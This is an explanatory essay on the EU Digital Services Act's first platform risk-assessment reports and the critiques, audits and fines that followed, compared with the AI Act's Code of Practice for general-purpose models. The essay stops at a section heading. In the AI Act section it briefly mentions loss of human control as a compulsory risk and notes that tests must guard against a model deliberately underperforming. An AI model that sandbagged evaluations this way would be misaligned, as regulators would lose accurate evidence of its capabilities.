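# The first EU Digital Services Act risk reports as a warning for AI self-assessment

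## What the Digital Services Act asks platforms to assess, and what they published

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. It requires the companies that run the largest services to write a yearly assessment of the harm those services may do to society. The companies began publishing these assessments in late November 2024. People concerned with AI study them because the EU's AI Act requires similar assessments from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models; *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) cites the two acts together. Because the platforms went first, their reports are early evidence of what large technology companies write when the law requires them to assess themselves.

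### From designation to publication

Under the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a platform or search engine as "very large" when it reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Anyone who views content on the service counts as a user, with or without an account. The European Board for Digital Services explains in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) that the act uses this cut-off because the biggest services have the most potential to affect their users. The Board brings together the national regulators, which the act calls Digital Services Coordinators.

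The special duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission designated the first group on 25 April 2023, and those companies had to complete their first risk assessments by 25 August (Jóźwiak, 2024, *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*). They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. For example, Meta sent the Commission an assessment of its planned move from professional fact-checkers to user-written notes, according to *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025).

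Article 34(1) names four categories of systemic risk that every assessment has to cover:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or the sale of dangerous goods;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
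- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The act does not define "systemic risk". Sullivan traces the term to financial regulation, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will threaten the whole system. The equivalent for a video app or a clothing shop is less obvious. It might be harm that spreads across several services, or harm to a society rather than to individual users.

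The companies must also assess how their products contribute to these risks. Article 34(2) lists five factors: recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions and their enforcement, the systems that select and show advertisements, and data practices. An assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. The recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) extend the assessment to legal content that adds to a risk, such as disinformation, and to interface designs that may encourage addictive behaviour.

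Once a company has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures. The article lists eleven kinds as examples, including redesigning an interface, changing a recommender system, moderating content faster, verifying users' ages and labelling deepfakes. When choosing measures, the company must weigh their effect on fundamental rights, particularly freedom of expression, and may consider its own economic capacity.

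Article 37 then requires the company to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of its compliance with the act's due diligence duties, including the risk assessment. The auditor may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not simply "positive", the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

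Under Article 40, the Commission and the national regulator can demand the data they need to check compliance and make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers can also obtain non-public data if the regulator has vetted them for independence and data security and they promise to publish their results free of charge. A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the ground that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) noted that the Commission was still consulting on the detailed rules on data access when the first reports came out.

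Under Article 42(4), a company must publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit and its response to the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. Regulators get each document as soon as it is complete. Before publishing, the company may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users, but it must give regulators the full version and its reasons for the cuts.

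The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties intentionally or negligently, and up to 1 percent for giving false or misleading answers to a request for information.

### Why the companies write the first assessment

The plainest reason for having platforms assess themselves is that they hold the data and know the product. An outsider sees one feed at a time, while the operator can see how a change to the ranking algorithm affects millions of feeds. The Act's recitals refer to "information asymmetries" that research should help to bridge. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) points to a problem beyond access, which is that regulators and researchers have often not known which questions to ask or which data to demand. A company's account of its internal tools gives them somewhere to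 start.

*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) also gives a constitutional reason why the Commission should not write the substantive standards itself. Public bodies are directly bound by guarantees of freedom of expression, so a regulator cannot limit how much misleading but legal speech a platform may amplify as freely as it can limit a factory's emissions. The older remedy, letting users appeal when a platform removes a post, does not address many of the harms, because they fall on people who never used the platform or agreed to its terms.

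Eder also says that self-assessment by a for-profit company lacks credibility. He finds a remedy in the act, a process he calls a "virtuous loop", in which civil society would supply much of the substance and the Commission would provide enforcement. A company assesses its risks with civil society groups and independent experts, then reports to the Commission, the Board and the auditors. They judge whether it has done enough and may press for other measures. The Commission and the Board then turn what they have learned into best practices and guidelines, which the company has to take into account in its next assessment. The guidelines would not be binding, but a company that ignored them would risk being found in breach of its duties.

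This is partly a description and partly a proposal. The articles fix the roles of the companies, the auditors, the Commission and the Board, but civil society's part in the risk assessments rests on a recital, and the Commission had to decide whether to give it any weight. Eder expected little from the auditors at first, since they had no particular expertise in content moderation and no agreed criteria to apply. He also thought the process could leave outside groups with less influence than before, because once risk assessment became a legal duty, company lawyers might advise against any consultation that regulators did not insist on. Shortly before publication, Jóźwiak raised the related worry that the companies had a "first mover advantage", because they would be the first to interpret the four broad categories and could set the benchmark for everyone else.

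### How a report scores a risk

Most of the large social media companies borrowed their method from corporate risk management. They estimate how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and combine the two into the inherent risk, the risk before any protective measures. They then rate their existing controls to get the residual risk, the risk that remains with those controls in place.

X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) includes enough of the arithmetic for a reader to follow how an entry was scored. X divided the four legal categories into 15 areas and scored each on five-point scales. Severity is weighted 50 percent on scope (how grave the harm is), 40 percent on scale (how many people it affects), and 10 percent on remediability (how hard it is to undo). Probability runs from 1, for something that may happen within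 a year, to 5, for something that happens every day. X multiplied severity by probability to get an inherent risk of up to 25, converted that to a five-point scale, and multiplied the result by a control score, which runs from 1 for "optimised" controls to 5 for "weak" ones.

For terrorist content, X described the inherent risk as the chance that extremists would exploit easy account creation, take over trending hashtags or post propaganda in replies to popular accounts. It scored scope 5, scale 5 and remediability 4. The weighted severity is 4.9, which X entered as 5. With a probability of 5, the inherent risk came to 25, or "critical". X's controls included a crisis protocol for violent attacks and membership of industry bodies against terrorism. It scored its controls 3, or "defined", which means they are documented and repeatable. The residual risk was 5 × 3 = 15, or "high". X attributed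 the remaining risk to the coded language and altered images that extremist groups use to get past its filters, and promised more proactive detection.

The entry for child sexual abuse material makes a useful comparison:

| | Terrorist content | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| Scope / scale / remediability | 5 / 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 5 |
| Severity, as entered | 5 | 5 |
| Probability | 5 | 5 |
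| Inherent risk (out of 25) | 25, critical | 25, critical |
| Inherent risk (out of 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Control score | 3, defined | 2.5, defined |
| Residual risk | 15, high | 12.5, medium |

X scored both risks at the maximum before accounting for its controls. One ended up "high" and the other "medium" only because their control scores differed by half a point, although X gave both sets of controls the same label. Across all 15 areas, X rated the residual risk high in two (the other was elections and civic discourse), medium in eight and low in five.

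X made one exception to its formula and rated the inherent risk of any event of the highest severity as at least "high". Without this exception, a catastrophe that almost never happens would score only 5 (a severity of 5 times a probability of 1), which normally counts as "low".

### The first release

By Albert's count, 19 of the 25 designated services published risk reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024. Services that the Commission designated later, such as Pornhub, Temu and Shein, had later deadlines.

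Most of the reports covered September 2022 to August 2023, so they were more than a year old when they were published. X had assessed its service as it stood around 31 July 2023. The Commission received that report on 14 September 2023, more than fourteen months before the public did, according to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only their more recent 2023–24 assessments, while Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both years. These differences came partly from confusion about the rules. On 26 November, after companies had begun publishing, the Commission said in a note that it expected the current year's reports. Sullivan reads this as asking for the reports a year earlier than the act's text requires, though Google and some others later released their 2024 reports.

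LinkedIn's report ran to fewer than 40 pages, those of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X to about 90 each, and Snapchat's to more than 200. Google covered its five platforms and its search engine in a single report. Nearly all the reports were PDFs, which researchers have to convert before they can analyse them in bulk. Only Wikipedia used an ordinary web page.

Only the TikTok and X reports had visible redactions. By Bernard's reading, TikTok mostly redacted the signals it uses to detect abuse. X redacted more, including many statistics and a list of the times it had used its crisis measures. Albert could not establish whether the other reports matched the versions regulators received.

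The companies had no common template. The Commission had published guidance on reducing risks to elections, but none on how to carry out a risk assessment as a whole. In Britain, by contrast, the regulator Ofcom issued lengthy guidance for the assessments that the Online Safety Act requires. The companies' methods differed. Meta broke its risks down into 122 items, most of them grouped under its existing content rules. Google listed 40, and called its own estimates of inherent risk "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", since it had never run its services without protections. TikTok scored only the risk that remained after mitigation and sorted the results into priority tiers. LinkedIn adapted a model from environmental impact assessment. A "medium" rating from one company therefore cannot be compared with a "medium" from another. Researchers compared the reports at a workshop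 in March 2025. According to Jóźwiak's summary in *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, they found that the companies had generally started from the four categories in Article 34 and had made little effort to define systemic risk.

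## What reviewers found, and whether later reports improved

The first detailed reviews appeared in March 2025. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an informal coalition of campaigners and academics, covered Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), written for the advocacy organisations Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined the same six services' reports for their content on elections and public debate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, a short university brief, followed in May and covered the assessments and audits of all 19 services that had published them.

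Only one of the main reviews follows the reports over time. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in March 2026, compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It concentrates on fundamental rights and assesses the reports against ECNL's earlier recommendations.

The reviewers had no access to company data, so for all four reviews they read the public reports closely and compared them with the law, outside research and the companies' other publications. Their complaints were much the same.

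### What the reports left out

A risk rating is of little use unless the reader knows what would have led to a different one. ECNL found that the companies listed their risk categories and severity criteria, but did not explain what level of risk they would accept or which measurements put a risk at one level rather than another. On fundamental rights, TikTok wrote that it "has assessed residual risk to be Medium in Year 3" but gave no substantive information on how it reached that rating. It named the five rights it considered most relevant without explaining how it chose them or how severely its service affected each.

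X was more open about its arithmetic in 2023, but Reich and Calabrese could not tell how it had arrived at the individual scores, and a difference of half a point could change a rating. They also could not tell how X's controls reduced the risks in practice.

The reviewers' second complaint was that companies wrote mostly about bad content and bad users, and little about their own products. X acknowledged that "heavy usage" of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm. In response, it cited a policy against promoting suicide or self-harm. The Coordination Group pointed out that this does little or nothing about heavy usage, since the policy governs what people post rather than how long they stay. Snap spent seven pages on well-being, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found no consideration of how disappearing messages, the Snap Map or a feature that recommended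 adults to minors might add to the risk.

X did cite research on its recommender system, though in an odd way. In 2021 the company, then called Twitter, studied its own algorithm with academic partners in seven countries. They found that mainstream right-wing parties gained at least as much from algorithmic amplification as left-wing parties, and often substantially more. In its risk report, X cited this study as evidence of how hard it is to establish that a recommender system causes political bias.

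Meta's reliance on its existing content rules may explain some of the neglect, since assessors who start from rules for users will tend to find violations by users. Reich and Calabrese also found that the Instagram report was "largely a replica" of the Facebook one, even though Instagram has a younger audience and emphasizes images.

Evidence that the protective measures worked was also scarce. TikTok called its rate of proactive removals "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation, and ECNL found the statement on ten pages of the 2025 report. A count of removals does not show how much illegal content remained or how many removals were mistakes. TikTok also listed a screen-time tool among its protections for minors, but internal documents that surfaced in US litigation indicated that the tool had little effect on the time teenagers spent in the app.

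The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested YouTube by simulating a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating disorder content. YouTube had claimed crisis resource panels as a protection, but the group found them in only two of the 27 EU countries.

The Coordination Group and its partners, whose members included nearly 200 organisations and researchers, reported that "none were consulted" on the assessments or the drafting of the reports. Some had met the companies at two industry events but saw no trace of their comments afterwards. According to ECNL, consultation was little better in the third round. X's list of outside contacts consisted mostly of governments and law enforcement, and TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference,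 without explaining what it had learned there.

### What the accuracy figures can show

When companies did publish numbers, they often claimed more than the numbers supported. X reported that between July 2024 and June 2025 users appealed about 2 percent of the posts it had labeled "restricted reach", and that 1 percent of those appeals succeeded. From this it inferred an accuracy of roughly 99 percent. ECNL objects that this covers only one of X's tools, but the inference is weak even for that tool.

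X's 99 percent figure is the share of appeals it rejected. If users appealed 200 of 10,000 labels and X reversed 2, the figure would be 99 percent however many of the other 9,800 labels were wrong. If 5 percent of those were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 95 percent. If 30 percent were wrong, it would be about 71 percent. Some users don't appeal because they accept the label, but others may not notice it or may expect to lose. The figure also leaves out posts that X should have labelled but missed.

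In the first half of 2025, TikTok received over 3 million complaints about moderation decisions and reinstated around 1.3 million items, or 43 percent. It also reported that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of appeals and the second a share of all automated decisions. If the automated systems removed 100 million items and were right about 98 million, for example, they made 2 million mistakes. People whose posts were removed unfairly have the most reason to complain, so 3 million appeals could easily include 1.3 million of those mistakes.

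If all 1.3 million reinstated items had been removed automatically, and every reinstatement corrected a real error, TikTok must have made at least 65 million automated removals for the error rate to be 2 percent or less. A smaller total would disprove the 98 percent figure, but a larger one would not prove it, since some mistakes are never appealed. ECNL adds that the published data do not show whether the appealed removals were automated. To settle the matter, independent reviewers would have to measure the error rate in a random sample of all automated removals, appealed or not.

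In the same period, YouTube reversed 247,357 of 483,750 contested decisions, just over half. Neither company discussed in its risk report why so many of its decisions were reversed, or how the errors affected freedom of expression.

### The Romanian election

In late November 2024, as the first reports were coming out, the ultranationalist Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Local civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying content favouring him, and a declassified intelligence brief alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The constitutional court annulled the result. The Commission then opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its political advertising policies and possible manipulation of its recommender system.

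TikTok had finished its report roughly a year earlier, so the fair test is whether it had foreseen this kind of risk. It placed elections and civic discourse in its top priority tier and gave them eight pages. The digital rights group EFF found that TikTok defined the risk in terms of election misinformation, without mentioning coordinated fake activity or manipulation of the recommender system. Reich and Calabrese found that TikTok did mention coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the same report, along with countermeasures such as monitoring threats on other platforms. Both readings may be right if TikTok described countermeasures to this behaviour but left it out of its definition of the election risk.

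TikTok gave no data on whether its measures worked. It did not report how many posts it had labelled or how well it enforced its ban on political advertisements, which EFF calls notoriously easy to circumvent. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, concluded that it could not assess the company's compliance on systemic risk because the Commission already had two investigations pending.

The case is limited evidence because the claims about TikTok's part in the election result were allegations, and a better report might not have changed anything. EFF itself doubts that any risk report could establish how a platform affects something as complicated as an election.

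### The case for the companies

Even the Coordination Group accepts that the process was meant as a "learning exercise" in which each round would improve on the last. Reich and Calabrese think the lack of a template may have helped, because a rigid structure could have hidden some issues. They also credit X for a clear layout and for citing research to justify its choices.

Reviewers want other companies to copy some of what Google and TikTok did. Google listed the possibility that YouTube's design "stimulates behavioural addictions in children" as a risk and described measures to address it, such as break reminders and turning off autoplay on supervised accounts. Google did not report whether these measures worked. TikTok's uniform tables made its report easier to follow.

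According to the Coordination Group, the companies say they publish so little evidence because detailed data could expose trade secrets or help people evade enforcement, and because the DSA does not explicitly require them to publish it. The first reason has some merit, but it does not justify leaving out nearly everything. The group listed many disclosures it considered safe, such as how many teenagers use parental controls and how many exposures to harmful content a design change prevents. Where exact ranking weights might be sensitive, it suggested that companies publish only which quarter of the range each weight falls into. The second reason is harder to judge for the public reports, though the act does require the assessments themselves to be diligent.

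Most of the reviewers are advocacy groups, and some objected partly that nobody had consulted them. They want more disclosure and would probably have asked for more whatever the companies published. They also focused on a few large social media and search services. But they quote the reports with page numbers, so anyone can check the examples. The Commission, which can demand internal data, later reached similar conclusions about several companies.

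### Later rounds and the audits

X and Meta later weakened some of the protections they had cited in their first reports. X had listed blocking among its safeguards against gender-based violence. In 2024 it changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts. Meta had cited its work with LGBT groups on hate speech and its strong policies against the abuse of women. In January 2025, weeks after publishing its report, it loosened its hateful conduct policy in ways that allowed more hostile speech about sex and gender. The Coordination Group wants both companies to restore the measures or show what assessment led to the changes. Changes like these can make a residual risk rating out of date before the next report.

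ECNL found that the second and third rounds of reports were better structured and easier to read, but saw no meaningful improvement in their content. Of the five platforms it reviewed, all but YouTube now had a separate section on fundamental rights. More companies admitted that automated moderation can itself harm freedom of expression, though none analysed the problem rigorously. None covered the full range of rights in the EU Charter. Language coverage remained poor, and X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

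The 2026 reports, not all of which were out by 1 December, changed more on some subjects. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime as a risk. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat a year earlier, but the reports now discuss it under many kinds of harm, and Google added risks from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with a tool that matches exact words, so they may have missed some passages. Still, the clearest change was in child protection, where the Commission had explained what it wanted, which suggests that the lack of guidance was part of the problem.

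Later reports also repeat earlier weaknesses. X, under investigation over sexualised images made with its own chatbot Grok, discussed such images mainly as something people make elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos that was.

The European Board for Digital Services has published two overviews of the most prominent risks and the measures against them. ECNL notes that the Board recognised civil society's role in enforcement. It still saw a need for the Commission to specify what data companies must disclose, and to what standard.

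The independent audits have had mixed results. EFF found almost no information in the first ones about the auditors' methods. Auditors can be firm, though. In 2026 FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adult users' privacy. Pornhub's repeated refusal shows that an audit alone cannot make a company change its service.

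### The Commission's decisions

Only the Commission can fine a very large platform for a poor risk assessment. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for transparency failures (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The cases below all include faults in the risk assessment itself.

| Company | Date | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
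|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | 28 May 2026 | Illegal products | Decision, €200 million fine |
| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | Decision, €550 million fine; the company announced an appeal |
| TikTok | 6 November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
| Meta | 3 December 2026 | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |

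In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case before the company has answered it. The company can contest the finding or avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The Temu decision bears most directly on the reviewers' complaints, because the Commission fined Temu for its risk assessment alone. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service. It had also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread those goods. To check how common illegal goods were, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers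 failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limit or parts that could choke a child. Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to correct its assessment.

The Commission gave AliExpress its larger fine for failures in both assessing and mitigating risks (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) adds that the Commission faulted the company's treatment of recommender and advertising systems. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026) and planned to appeal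 (DW, 2026).

Both companies are marketplaces, possibly because product risks are easier to prove. An inspector can buy a charger and test it, but it is much harder to establish how a video feed affects a teenager's mood. The Commission has not yet reached a final decision in its cases about social media feeds. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design, which TikTok called "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, citing infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*).

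The November finding against TikTok concerns a gap that the Coordination Group had identified 20 months earlier. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. In its 2023 report, TikTok said it diversified what younger users saw. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly.

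The Commission's case against Meta is similar. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that Meta did not properly assess the likelihood or severity of scam advertisements, or examine familiar tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments. Meta had identified this risk, which the Commission says "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports.

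## Risk assessment of general-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for and reduce the systemic risks their own products create, much as the DSA does for the companies it covers. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks. The detailed rules date from July 2025, about eight months after the first DSA reports. They require far more evidence than the DSA does, but the public gets much less to read.

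### Which models the act covers

The DSA applies to services with enough users, whereas the AI Act uses mainly computing power to decide which models face its stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that trigger these rules if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is slightly above the threshold.

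The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Companies must notify the Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk. This includes open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

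The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

### From Article 55 to a Model Report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

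The working detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55* (2024), a company that neither follows the Code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

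The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires each signatory to write a framework for managing risks, and then to take every covered model through the same process before release.

The company starts by identifying risks. It must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and describe scenarios in which each identified risk might occur.

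Next, the company evaluates the model. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill a relevant attacker would have, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The company then uses the results and other research to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

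The company then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable "tiers" of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.

Suppose a company decides that a model reaches the company's upper cyber tier when it can break into half of a set of simulated networks, and sets a margin of 10 percentage points. A model that breaks into 42 percent is below the tier but inside the margin, so the company has to treat it as having reached the tier. The company would have to add the protections it has promised for that tier, such as giving access only to vetted users, and assess the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company is not allowed to release the model. These numbers are invented,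 and the Code leaves each company to choose its own.

Finally, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also compare two levels of risk, one with safeguards in place and one when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it.

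### Where the AI rules are stronger and weaker

The table compares the two regimes. The comparison comes from the legal texts and the Code rather than from a commentator.

| | DSA | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the risks | The law names four broad categories; companies fill them in | The act gives a definition; the Code names four risks and companies add others |
| Time of assessment | Every year, and before critical new features | Before release and after material changes; usually at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
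| Metrics | None fixed | Measurable tiers for the four named risks, chosen by the company |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of legal compliance | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions; no yearly statutory audit |
| What the regulator receives | The full report | The full report, except for cuts that national security law requires |
| What the public sees | The report, with cuts for confidentiality and security | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
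| Researchers' access | Non-public data, for researchers vetted by a regulator | Free access to the model, for evaluators chosen by the company |
| Maximum fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The tiers address one of the main complaints about the DSA reports, that nobody could tell what would have led to a different rating. A company that has committed to a measurable tier cannot easily adjust the result. It must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It can change the tiers later, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

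The Code still leaves room for vagueness. A company could choose tiers that its models are unlikely to reach for years, and the AI Office would have to judge whether its justification was good enough. The Code also accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which by themselves are no more informative than the labels in the DSA reports.

The Code should produce better evidence about safeguards than the DSA reports did. TikTok counted removals, but a company that relies on a safeguard under the Code has to test how well it works, including against people trying to get round it. The assessment also has to focus on the product, which many DSA reports neglected, because the tests measure what the model can do.

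The Code's external evaluation is narrower than a DSA audit. External evaluators test the model for particular risks, while a DSA auditor examines whether the company has met its legal duties. Good external tests of a model's hacking skills would not reveal that the company had overlooked some other risk. The company can also skip external evaluation if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

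It may also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model that went on the market before the Code can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption should matter little for the most capable new models, because the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor differences.

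Without a yearly audit, the AI Office has to do more of the checking itself. In July 2025 the chairs of the drafting group wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also recommended paying well above normal government salaries, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

The largest loss compared with the DSA is in what companies must publish. Every outside review of the DSA reports depended on companies having to publish them. Signatories of the Code need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company will presumably decide first. Outsiders might never know whether a Model Report is excellent or as thin as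 some DSA reports. There are good reasons to keep some details of dangerous capabilities secret, but they don't justify denying the public a right to a redacted report. AI companies publish a good deal under their own policies, but they can change those policies.

Under the European Commission's chapter, a suitable number of independent evaluators are to receive free access to a company's most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. But this access doesn't include records of how the models are used, so an evaluator could find out whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, but not how many people have had such a conversation.

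### Two opposite warnings about "systemic risk"

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They object mainly to the AI Act's requirement that a risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They interpret this to mean that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in those models than in older ones.

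Help with making biological weapons would qualify. False statements by chatbots, known as hallucinations, might not, because newer models tend to make fewer of them. In a 2024 study that the scholars cite, the rate fell from 40 percent with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 29 percent with GPT-4. A harm could therefore reach millions of people and still fall outside the definition. A model may also stop counting as one of the most advanced when a competitor overtakes it, even if people keep using it as before. The DSA has no such condition and does not require a risk to affect the EU market.

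Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Code for leaving discrimination and most other threats to fundamental rights off its list of compulsory risks. Companies must consider these threats when they compile their own lists, but the scholars doubt that they will do so reliably. The Code's acceptance criteria are another reason for doubt, because they require measurable tiers only for the four named risks. A company that considers tiers unsuitable for discrimination may use some other standard, which would leave it almost as free as TikTok was when it rated its risk to fundamental rights "medium".

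However, their argument is about which harms the law recognises, and recognising more harms does not guarantee a better assessment. The DSA has always named fundamental rights, yet none of the companies in ECNL's review covered the full range of them, even in the third round. The Code's narrower list may make its tests possible, because it is easier to measure whether a model can find a software flaw than whether it has damaged public debate.

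In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) worry that regulators will intervene too much. They think phrases such as negative effects on "society as a whole" are vague enough for officials to use against opinions they dislike. The Commission is a political body, and the AI Office belongs to the same department that enforces the DSA. As evidence, they cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wanted to investigate how X was handling the Israel-Hamas conflict. The Commission opened an investigation within weeks.

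They wrote before the Code existed, and the four risks it names make their concern less pressing. Three have little to do with political opinion. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is closer, since its definition covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, and the companies' wider lists may include hateful or false content. Both of the Commission's fines for poor DSA risk assessments involve online marketplaces, so they give little support to the fear of censorship. Still, the concern is a reason to be careful about widening the definition in the way Hacker and colleagues want, because broad categories can let companies off lightly and also give officials more discretion.

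### Models inside very large platforms

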